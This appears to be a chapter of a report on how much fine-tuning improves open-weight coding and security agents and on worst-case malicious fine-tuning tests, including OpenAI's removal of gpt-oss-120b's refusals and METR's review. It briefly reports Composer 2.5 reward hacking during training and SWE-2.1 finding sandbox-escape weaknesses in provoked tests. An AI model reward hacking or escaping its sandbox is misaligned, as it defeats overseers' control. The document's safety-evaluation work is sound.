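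Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger training effort than DeepSWE's. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights, and continued its pretraining on a large body of code. It then gave the model a short round of supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning in the same harness that Cursor's customers use. The gain in the table is for all three stages together.

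The largest gain, 25 points, is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Its tasks differ a lot from the public ones: the typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two versions of SWE-bench, and the typical request is only 390 characters. The tasks are private, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. But only Cursor can run the test, and it is the one that most resembles Composer 2's training.

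On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has repair tasks in several programming languages, Composer 2's gain over the original model, Kimi K2.5, depends on whose score for Kimi K2.5 is used. Cursor measured 65.1% in its own harness, which gives a gain of 8.6 points. Moonshot had reported 73.0%, which reduces the gain to 0.7 points. On Terminal-Bench, using Moonshot's score reduces the gain from 14.4 points to 10.9. Moonshot may have used more generous settings, so its scores aren't necessarily the fairer baseline. Still, much of Composer 2's gain on SWE-bench Multilingual seems to have come from learning to do in Cursor's harness what Kimi K2.5 could already do in another.

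Cursor also offers evidence that its training gave the agent new abilities as well as making it more reliable. On Cursor's held-out tasks, both the average score and the best result from several attempts rose throughout training. In the reasoning experiments by Yue and colleagues, training had raised the average but lowered the best result. Cursor shows its result only as curves on its own tasks. The curves cover the reinforcement stage, so they don't measure what the agent gained from the extra pretraining on code that came before it.

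Cursor's algorithm, like DeepSWE's, leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Cursor found that the division gave far too much weight to small differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group was equally correct.

Cursor did not disclose at launch that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but users worked it out. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice president as saying that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the original. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing on Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot had. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026 and built on the same model, Cursor puts its own share at 85%, or more than five times Moonshot's, which is fine-tuning on a scale that few outsiders could afford.

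Scores for Composer 2.5 also vary with who runs the test. According to gentic.news, Cursor reported 79.8% for it on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cognition, a competitor, listed it at 71.6%. That eight-point difference is about as large as the gain Cursor had measured for Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on an index of coding agents by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The index ranks finished products, so it can't show how much of the result came from Cursor's training and how much from its harness.

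Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had used for the model's predecessor, and reported that this led to more reward hacking. It said it caught the problems through automated monitoring.

### Cognition's SWE models

Cognition had been a customer of Agent RFT, OpenAI's service for training GPT-5 agents, but by July 2026 it was training Kimi models itself. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) reported gains of 4 to 12 points over Kimi K2.7 Code on three tests. They stressed that Moonshot had already trained that model extensively with reinforcement learning, and argued that the gains cast doubt on the idea that post-training has a ceiling. SWE-1.7 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on one test and slightly lower on the other two, and it scored lower than Opus 4.8 on all three.

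Two months later, Cognition applied an improved version of the method to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) reports smaller gains, between 4.5 and 5.8 points on four tests. The 5.8-point gain was on the main set of FrontierCode 1.1, which has 100 tasks, so it amounts to about six tasks and could be due to chance alone. Chance is a less likely explanation for gains of similar size on all four tests.

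SWE-2 came within a few points of the best closed models on three of the tests, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1. The older Terminal-Bench 2.1, where SWE-2 had the highest score listed, did not show this gap.

Cognition did pay attention to inference cost, which many reports ignore. It trained all of SWE-2's effort settings together, with the reward

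R = S − λC

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, C is the cost of the rollout, and λ is a penalty that differs between settings. Cognition reports that training improved on Kimi K3 along the whole range of costs, so the gain did not come simply from longer attempts. SWE-2 also scored within a point of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode at 64% lower cost, but some of that saving presumably belongs to Kimi K3.

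At its medium setting, SWE-2 averaged 53 steps per FrontierCode task, compared with 127 for SWE-1.7, and scored higher. The two are built on different Kimi models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from Cognition's training.

SWE-2.1, which Cognition released on 24 November 2026, makes it harder to believe that outsiders have less and less to add, despite the small gains on Kimi K3. It is built on the same Kimi K3, but Cognition trained it for longer and on a wider range of tasks, including science and computer security. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) compares it with SWE-2 and with Kimi K3.1, a newer version that Moonshot had released in the meantime.

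| Test | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1, untuned | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 47.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 65.8 |
| ProgramBench | 17.0 | 44.0 | 31.5 | 65.0 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 63.7 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| SWE Marathon v1.2 | 32.5 | 54.9 | 38.8 | 73.1 |
| ExploitBench | 36.1 | 80.0 | 74.7 | 91 |
| ExploitGym, intended exploits | 12.1 | 27.3 | 20.7 | 34.5 |
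| CWE-Bench v2 | 54.0 | 65.8 | 63.5 | 67.3 |

On the five programming tests in the upper part of the table, SWE-2.1 scored 7 to 27 points higher than SWE-2. Cognition doesn't give Kimi K3's scores, but SWE-2 had beaten Kimi K3 on every test in September, so the total gain from outside training is probably larger. The modest gains in September therefore had more to do with that training run than with any limit in Kimi K3.

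### Newer models without outside training

Kimi K3.1 had no training from Cognition but beat SWE-2 on every test in that table except FrontierCode 2.0. It also beat SWE-2.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and came within a few points of that model on SWE-Atlas QA and CWE-Bench.

This had happened with each earlier Cognition model too. Kimi K2.7 Code, before any outside training, scored 72.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the tuned SWE-1.6 scored 39.7%. Kimi K2.7 Code was also far ahead on the other two tests listed by Pan and colleagues. Kimi K3 then beat SWE-1.7 on all four of the September tests, by 2 points on FrontierCode and by 31 on DeepSWE. In the same July table, Kimi K2.7 Code beat Cursor's Composer 2.5 on two of three tests, though a competitor supplied those figures.

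A tuned model's lead over the newest untuned one has thus lasted a few months at most, except on tests close to what the company trained it for. The clearest exception is FrontierCode, on which SWE-2.1 scored twice as high as Kimi K3.1. Cognition has said that it applies the same principles of good software engineering in that benchmark and in its training.

The training system stays useful for longer. Cognition built SWE-2 with the infrastructure and recipe from SWE-1.7 and three times as many training environments. When Moonshot releases a stronger model, Cognition can repeat the training on it. An outsider who has done this once can probably improve the next model too, and sooner after its release.

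### Results from Agent RFT customers

The evidence about OpenAI's Agent RFT is thinner. It comes mainly from talks in which OpenAI staff described customers they had chosen, and they had little reason to include failures. Several of these customers reported fewer tool calls, which usually make an agent faster and cheaper to run. That can justify the training even if accuracy barely changes, but a limit in the harness or a sentence in the prompt might achieve some of the same reduction.

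The tuned models are private, so outsiders can't measure how much fine-tuning could improve performance. To judge the service as a whole, they would also need to know how many customers tried it and gained little.

### Security and narrower jobs

The best-documented gains outside ordinary programming are in computer security. SWE-2.1 more than doubled SWE-2's score on ExploitBench and on ExploitGym, where an agent has to exploit a weakness in software to capture a hidden piece of text called a flag. Cognition also counted flags captured by any route, including routes the test's designers hadn't intended. By that measure the score rose from 18.1% to 44.8%.

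The baseline is another model that Cognition had tuned for coding. That tuning might have raised or lowered Kimi K3's security skills, so these figures don't measure gains over Kimi K3 itself. The size of the gain also depends on how long the agents can work. SWE-2.1 often worked on an exploit for several hours, and each doubling of the time added roughly the same number of captured flags. Cognition says SWE-2.1 gained more from extra time than the original did, so a short test would understate the difference between them.

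During training, Cognition repeatedly tested whether the model could escape from its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in. The model found new weaknesses in the sandbox four times, even though Cognition's staff had already searched for them. Cognition designed the test to provoke such attempts, so they don't show that the model would try to escape on its own.

The untuned Kimi K3.1 was again close behind SWE-2.1 on two of the security tests, with 74.7% on ExploitBench and 63.5% on CWE-Bench. The gap was wider on ExploitGym, where Kimi K3.1 scored 20.7% and SWE-2.1 scored 27.3%. Two closed models, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon, did better than SWE-2.1 on that test.

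For narrower jobs, a small tuned model can sometimes replace a large one. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Cognition and Applied Compute trained with reinforcement learning to find bugs in code. They measured it by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls if a model misses real bugs or reports false ones. On tests similar to the training data, the model scored 0.09 below Claude Opus 4.6 before training, and training closed the gap. On tests unlike the training data, the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.29.

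The improvement relative to Opus 4.6 was larger on the unfamiliar tests (0.20) than on the familiar ones (0.09), so the training carried over in part. But the original model was much further behind on the unfamiliar tests, and the fine-tuned model still fell well short of Opus 4.6, which had not been tuned for the task.

The main benefit of fine-tuning can be speed. Cognition says that SWE-grep, which it trained only to find relevant code in a project, matches leading models at that task in about a tenth of the time. A company that runs thousands of searches an hour may value that speed more than a few points of accuracy.

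Reported results for web research are less favourable. Reinforcement learning slightly lowered the one-attempt score of Zhai and colleagues' search agent, and the web-browsing agent in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* made large gains only on tasks it usually failed. Both agents were small models, and a company that spent as much on web research as Cursor spends on coding might get much better results.

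### Where the gains are largest

The table lists the gains by type of task, in rounded percentage points. The gains come from different harnesses and test versions, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

| Task type | Comparison | Gain | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing Python projects (SWE-bench Verified) | Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE | 19 | Together AI |
| | A 72-billion-weight model before and after training | 28 | *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* |
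| A company's own programming work (CursorBench) | Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 | 25 | Cursor |
| Repairs in several programming languages (SWE-bench Multilingual) | Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 | 9, or 1 with Moonshot's baseline | Cursor |
| | Kimi K2.7 Code and SWE-1.7 | 4 | Pan and colleagues |
| Command-line work (versions of Terminal-Bench) | Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 | 14, or 11 with Moonshot's baseline | Cursor |
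| | Kimi K2.7 Code and SWE-1.7 | 9 | Pan and colleagues |
| | Kimi K3 and SWE-2 | 5 to 6 | Cognition |
| Exploiting software weaknesses (ExploitGym) | SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 | 15 | Cognition |
| Office work (OfficeBench) | Codev in its original harness | 21 | Chen |
| | Codev in an evolved harness | 12 | Chen |
| Web browsing | Tasks the agent usually failed | 22 | *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* |
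| | Tasks the agent had mostly mastered | 4, possibly 0 | *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* |
| Questions needing two linked searches | Qwen2.5-7B, one attempt | −3 | Zhai and colleagues |

Large gains are common where the original model was small or started from a low score. Such a model has more failures to correct, and many of them may be simple, such as badly formed tool calls or stopping too early. A better harness also helps these models most, as GPT-5.4 nano's 15-point difference suggests, so the gains from training and from the harness probably overlap a good deal.

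Fine-tuning also helps when the tools or the form of the work differ from what the original model was trained on. Kimi K2.5 scored about eight points lower on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's harness than in Moonshot's own tests, and Composer 2, the fine-tuned version, recovered those points. The developer of a general model can't train it for every company's tools, so other companies will probably still be able to improve it this way.

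It is less clear whether training favours a company's own benchmark. Composer 2 gained most on CursorBench and SWE-1.7 gained most on FrontierCode, but these tests also had the lowest starting scores. Measured as the share of the original model's failures that training removed, Composer 2's gain was still largest on CursorBench, at 40%. SWE-1.7's was 32% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and only 17% on FrontierCode.

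The gains from fine-tuning are small or absent when the original model has already mastered the tasks, or when its baseline score comes from a harness that suits it. Some also disappear when the fine-tuned model is compared with the original developer's next release. SWE-2.1 is the strongest evidence that fine-tuning can still produce large gains on an already capable model, particularly on work that takes hours. However, those gains required a specialist company with a large collection of training tasks, and only Cognition has measured them.

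## Worst-case fine-tuning tests of open-weight models

Cognition built SWE-2.1 from weights that anyone can download, and the extra training made it much better at exploiting software weaknesses. Someone who wanted to attack computers or make a biological weapon could train the same weights for that purpose, and the developer that released them could neither stop the training nor recall the model. Before release, however, the developer can do the harmful training itself and test the resulting model, a practice called worst-case fine-tuning. OpenAI calls it malicious fine-tuning.

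OpenAI ran a worst-case fine-tuning test in 2025 on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), published the same day as the model, describes the method and results. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker won't use the model as released.

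### The adversary OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on model abilities that could cause severe harm, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model counts as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI wanted to know whether fine-tuning could raise gpt-oss-120b to High in biology or cybersecurity. It left out self-improvement because the model was far from High there and modest extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

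The imagined adversary knows machine learning well, has good software for reinforcement learning, can collect training data on harmful subjects and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on GPU time. It can't build a model as good as gpt-oss-120b from scratch. (An adversary that could would gain little from the release.)

That budget is large for fine-tuning, at more than forty times the rough cost of DeepSWE's final training run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the original gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $5.3 million at $2.50 an hour, also a seven-figure sum. An adversary at the top of the assumed range could therefore pay for one such run, but would mainly lack the expertise, the data and the money for the experiments that come before a successful run.

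OpenAI played the adversary with the same reinforcement-learning system it uses for its own reasoning models. Few attackers would have anything as good.

### Refusals, biology and security

OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing, using a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. With only mild tuning of the training settings, refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on a test of difficult science questions. Wallace and colleagues tested this helpful-only version separately, so readers can see how much of a later gain came from compliance and how much from further training.

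For biology, the reinforcement learning continued with a web browser available during each rollout. The tasks included answering expert-level biology questions and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill where the model had trailed human experts most in early experiments.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained another version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are competition puzzles that involve breaking into a program or decoding a file. The agent had a command line, common hacking tools and a browser. Solutions to many of these challenges have been published, so the researchers blocked the websites that carried the solutions. They used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop training and held out the hardest set of challenges, meant for professionals, for the final test.

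### Results in biology

Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. The table compares the fully trained version with human experts and with other models. (o3 was a closed OpenAI reasoning model, and the open-weight models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.)

| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss-120b after biology training |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts; below o3; no clear difference from the three open-weight models |
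| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below that score; one point above o3; level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below the experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3; clearly above the three open-weight models |

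Scores changed most on the long written answers. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, and the trained version outscored the human experts. But the model already had the knowledge, so the gain mainly measures how well the refusals had worked.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser. The browser's contribution is partly due to the harness, because OpenAI had already taught the original model to browse and an attacker could connect it to a search tool without changing any weights. That part of the gain would therefore not count as headroom. A better harness couldn't easily have replaced the training that removed refusals, because tools don't help when a model refuses to answer.

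SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the trained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In a broader assessment, which included manual attempts to misuse the models, SecureBio found the trained model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

OpenAI's conclusion depends on the comparison with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. A model that scores no better than o3 should therefore be below High too. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group accepted this for both biology and security. The comparison is more reassuring the further o3 was below the High threshold. But OpenAI had treated a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology only weeks earlier, so o3 can't have been very far below it.

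Small differences between models mean little here. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a score of 40% has a 95% interval of about ±9 points. The one-point lead over o3 on laboratory know-how could easily be chance. The model card reports results for the final released version instead of a near-final one, and in those results o3 has the highest score on that test as well.

Wallace and colleagues also asked how much releasing gpt-oss-120b would add to what attackers could already download. On most biology tests, some existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched its score. They concluded that the release might add a little to biological risk but would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do. They had not fine-tuned the other models or given them the same tools, so the comparison erred on the side of caution by making gpt-oss-120b look more dangerous relative to them than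 it was.

### Results in security

Security training had a much smaller effect. The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the error bars. In the model card, OpenAI puts the trained version three points below o3.

OpenAI also tested the agents on five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes a series of linked steps, such as stealing a password on one machine and using it on another. Without hints, every model scored zero, including o3. Wallace and colleagues mention some success with hints, but the model card reports that no model solved any of the networks even then. A score of zero shows that a model lacked important skills, but not whether fine-tuning brought it closer to having them, because an agent that used to fail at the first step and now fails at the last still scores zero.

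Wallace and colleagues explain the small gain by reviewing the methods that had worked in biology. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original model never refused the security tasks. Browser access hardly helped either. Even after training with the browser, the agent didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%.

Most failures came from general weaknesses of agents rather than a lack of security knowledge. The agent waited too long for slow commands, made badly formed tool calls, ignored hints, dropped promising approaches and guessed at the answer when it should have kept working. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-120b extensively on agent tasks. The researchers thought this training had captured the easy improvements before release, which would explain why further training on security puzzles added little.

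They tried several other methods, and none added more than four points:

- They fine-tuned the model on successful transcripts from a precursor of o3, both as written and reworded by gpt-oss-120b so that they would resemble its own output.
- They had the model propose several next actions at each step and pick the best one.
- They looked at how far an attacker could get by simply trying again.

For repeated attempts, they fitted a curve of the form

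pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α allows for the fact that an agent tends to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it were 0.5, say, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones, since √367 ≈ 19. On their fitted curve, the agent would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That is an extrapolation, but it illustrates a real difference between attackers. Someone searching downloaded source code for weaknesses can afford hundreds of failures, while someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably can't.

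### How close this came to the worst case

The biology result is a more convincing estimate of what a capable attacker could have achieved in 2025, because fine-tuning removed almost all refusals and the training included the model's weakest skills. Wallace and colleagues give some of the reasons why the security result is less convincing.

The tests used only 264 training challenges, whereas DeepSWE gained 19 points in programming after training on about 4,500 tasks. Some of the 264 were presumably too easy or too hard to teach the model much. The set included many cryptography challenges but none involving previously unknown weaknesses in real software.

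The choice of score may also have hidden some improvement. OpenAI reported pass@12, but in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the benefit of reinforcement learning showed up mainly in the first attempt. An agent that went from solving a challenge one time in six to solving it every other time would be far more useful to an attacker who gets one try, but its pass@12 would rise only from about 89% to nearly 100%. (That example assumes independent attempts.)

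The security tests used a simple harness. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents did better when one model kept track of the overall plan and handed parts of it to others, but they did not build such a system. Specialised security software might also have helped. In the model card, OpenAI describes the security scores as probable "lower bounds on model capability", because better harnesses could raise them substantially. It presents the biology tests, by contrast, as an attempt to find the model's upper limit.

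The tests may also have missed what an attacker could gain by restoring knowledge to the model. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data and roughly halved some other biology datasets. An attacker could put such material back through further pretraining, which the researchers didn't try. They compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way, after training both to stop refusing. The two did about equally well on biology. This suggests that an attacker would gain little by restoring the data, though it also means the reduction had done little to make the model safer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this result with other studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. They suspect that the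 details of the filtering matter, and model cards often leave those details out.

Later results suggest that general training doesn't use up the easy gains in all strong models, although that was a reasonable explanation for one model in 2025. Cognition's first round of training on Kimi K3 brought only small gains, which fits OpenAI's account, but its second more than doubled the score on ExploitBench. A small gain in a worst-case test is weak evidence of a limit on what fine-tuning can add, because the next training run may go better.

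Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can say its own model adds little risk, but together the releases can still reach a dangerous level. They thought even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### METR's review

Before release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on the method as outside reviewers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

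In October 2025, METR published an account of its own part. It had made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR's table lists eight as adopted and one as partly addressed, which probably explains the difference.

| Subject of the recommendation | Made | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Getting better performance out of the model | 7 | 5 |
| Further tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
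| Other information | 3 | 1, and another in part |

Several of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the test of errors in published protocols. When METR did its review, o3 had exceeded the expert score on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. A model that exceeded it there too might count as High, so METR wanted to be sure the test worked and OpenAI had trained the model properly for it. In response, OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test that had overstated performance, ran all the models again, and added the training on protocols with deliberate errors.

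OpenAI rejected a recommendation to have the model choose among several candidate answers on every test, saying it had already tried this in some of the experiments and expected little further gain. This was one of three urgent recommendations that OpenAI did not adopt. All three apparently came from reviewers other than METR, since METR considered all six of its own at least partly addressed.

OpenAI only partly addressed one request, which was for clear criteria for calling a model High and the reasons for those criteria. OpenAI answered that it judges holistically, based on test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised this again after publication, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

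This matters more than the other gaps because the test's purpose was to find out whether fine-tuning could push the model past a threshold. A better harness or more data could easily have changed the result if the threshold was three points above the trained model's score, but probably not if it was 20 points above. Outsiders can check, at least in outline, how OpenAI trained the model, but not how far its score was from the threshold.

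METR's review was narrow. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risks, would improve the training or the tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or advise on whether to release it. It started with a draft and transcripts for o4-mini, on which OpenAI had tried out the method before using it on gpt-oss-120b. METR also didn't consider adversaries with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or misuse that happens in separate steps, such as when a biotechnology start-up retrains the model for ordinary research and publishes the weights, which someone else then misuses.

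METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. It removed a reference to differences between the published study and an earlier draft, because OpenAI regards its drafts as confidential. The reference was in the passage about the criteria for High, the one urgent point on which METR was still dissatisfied.

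### Open-weight models released in 2026

Researchers outside the companies increasingly treat these tests as a requirement. Casper and colleagues, whose co-authors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, call them necessary for judging the real risks of an open-weight model and list them among the field's unsolved technical problems. They note that people have already published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to remove safeguards, and that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that many users lack the skill or motive to do this, and that the concern is a small number of highly motivated people.

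*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. It also asks developers to consider other changes that outsiders can make, such as merging the model with another, compressing it, or editing its weights directly. OpenAI's study covered reinforcement learning and, briefly, imitation and a few changes to the harness.

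In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents that run on a personal computer. Its model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, describes no test of a version fine-tuned to do harm. Meta's safety framework didn't require a full assessment because the model is generally less capable than Muse Spark, the larger model Meta derived it from. Meta still ran biology and chemistry tests and rated the risk moderate or lower.

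| Test, % correct | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 |
| Human pathogens | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| Errors in protocols | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

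Muse Glimmer did about as well as other open-weight models of its size and worse than Kimi K3 on every test. Meta concluded from this that the release was unlikely to enable new threats. Like OpenAI, Meta compared its model with existing ones, but it did not test a fine-tuned version, which had given OpenAI's argument much of its strength. Wallace and colleagues said that such a comparison should not be used alone. Meta's conclusion may well be right, since an attacker with enough hardware would probably start from Kimi K3, but the comparison does not show how dangerous Kimi K3 is.

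Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's cybersecurity rating from that of Muse Spark 1.0 rather than from a separate test. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes Muse Spark as the model behind the company's assistant, Meta AI. Muse Spark 1.0 is the stronger model and its risk was rated moderate or lower, so Meta concluded that the same was true of Muse Glimmer. The inference works for the two models as released, but it is weaker for a Muse Glimmer that someone has trained on security tasks. A small model with special training can catch up with a larger one in a narrow field, as the bug-finding model SWE-Check did with Claude Opus 4.6 on familiar kinds of bugs.

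Meta explicitly left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment of an earlier open-weight model, Code World Model, assuming that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. OpenAI assumed the opposite. This assumption largely determines whether a developer runs a worst-case test. Meta's position is harder to defend now that ready-made training software comes with the models.

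In October 2026, Meta released a much larger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion weights and describes it as built for coding and agent work. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the same day. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because outsiders can modify open weights, and that the model met Meta's criteria for release. Mint doesn't report whether Meta also tried to train the model to do harm. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from gpt-oss-120b with little trouble despite its extensive safety training, although extra safety training should make refusals harder to remove.

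Meta's table reports an outside test of Kimi K3 in biology, apparently of the model as Moonshot released it. The table doesn't show whether Moonshot or anyone else has tested a version fine-tuned for harm. It is also unclear whether anyone has tested such versions of DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 4.

In security, Cognition's work on Kimi K3 comes closest to such a test, although Cognition was building a product rather than trying to measure the worst case. Apart from its intent, Cognition resembled the adversary OpenAI had imagined, because it had computer-security tasks in its training mix, a large budget and months of experience with earlier Kimi models. SWE-2.1 still scored below Claude Opus 5.5 on all three security benchmarks, much as the tuned gpt-oss-120b had scored below o3. But scoring below the best closed model is less reassuring than it was in 2025, because closed models have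 become far better at breaking into computers.

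## What developers promise and report about fine-tuning in evaluations

Customers can fine-tune a closed model only while its developer sells that service, but the developer's own staff can make a specialised version at any time. Someone who stole the weights could also train them as freely as Cognition trained Kimi K3.

Before testing a model for dangerous capabilities, the developer has to decide how much to prepare it. The developer can test the version it plans to release, make a helpful-only version, build a better harness, or go as far as worst-case fine-tuning. OpenAI used worst-case fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b, but developers' reports on closed models hardly ever describe it.

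A developer may have run a fine-tuning test even if its report doesn't mention one. For Code World Model, we know the test wasn't done because Meta said it had left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment.

### OpenAI's promise of 2023

OpenAI made the most demanding promise. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, published as a beta in December 2023, said its tests should reflect the worst known case in each area of risk. OpenAI would therefore test base models with carefully written prompts, and also "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" without safeguards. For biology, it would have had to collect data on a subject such as virology and train the model on it before running the tests. The promise applied whether or not customers could fine-tune the model.

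In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called OpenAI's commitment on fine-tuning in evaluations "truly laudable" and said no other company had made one like it. But he couldn't tell from the public reports whether OpenAI was following through. He thought every leading company should test versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, and said that companies unwilling to do so could still make smaller improvements. In the discussion below the post, he added that companies sometimes use versions specialised for a field internally and don't seem to test those either.

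One reader commented there that his team had helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022. He said he had warned then that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. His colleagues agreed that fine-tuning would become important, and used weaker methods in the meantime. Almost three years later, he was surprised that it still wasn't a normal part of testing.

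In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had kept its promise only in a limited way. The company had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older and less capable model, but had never reported how newer reasoning models such as o1 and o3-mini would score after similar training. People familiar with such tests told the newspaper that they were expensive because they require outside experts, special datasets, engineers and computing power. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning in evaluations. It said it was confident that its methods were the best it could use and that its reports described them openly.

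### What version 2 changed

Days later, OpenAI replaced the framework with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company still wants its tests to approximate everything that the attackers it has in mind could get out of a model. It promises to use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best harnesses available. Fine-tuning now appears only as an example of how to match the tests to attackers' likely access: "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

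Adler responded on X that OpenAI no longer required tests of fine-tuned models and had left this out of its list of changes. The wording supports his first point, at least for closed models. The 2023 text covered every model OpenAI assessed, while version 2, from 2025, mentions fine-tuning only for models whose weights OpenAI will publish. OpenAI could still fine-tune a closed model for a test under version 2, but it no longer promises to. The reply to the Financial Times came before version 2 was out, so it addresses the complaint about OpenAI's practice but not the one about the new wording.

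OpenAI did keep the narrower promise. Four months after publishing version 2, it released gpt-oss-120b and reported the worst-case tests.

Version 2 also explains that OpenAI prefers faster tests because it expected to release models more often and wanted evaluations that could keep up. Every model the framework covers therefore goes through largely automated tests. OpenAI adds slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or red-teaming by experts, when its Safety Advisory Group asks for them. The group could ask for tests of a fine-tuned version, but OpenAI doesn't list fine-tuning among its examples.

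Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing models it judged high-risk if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The Decoder noted that the update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

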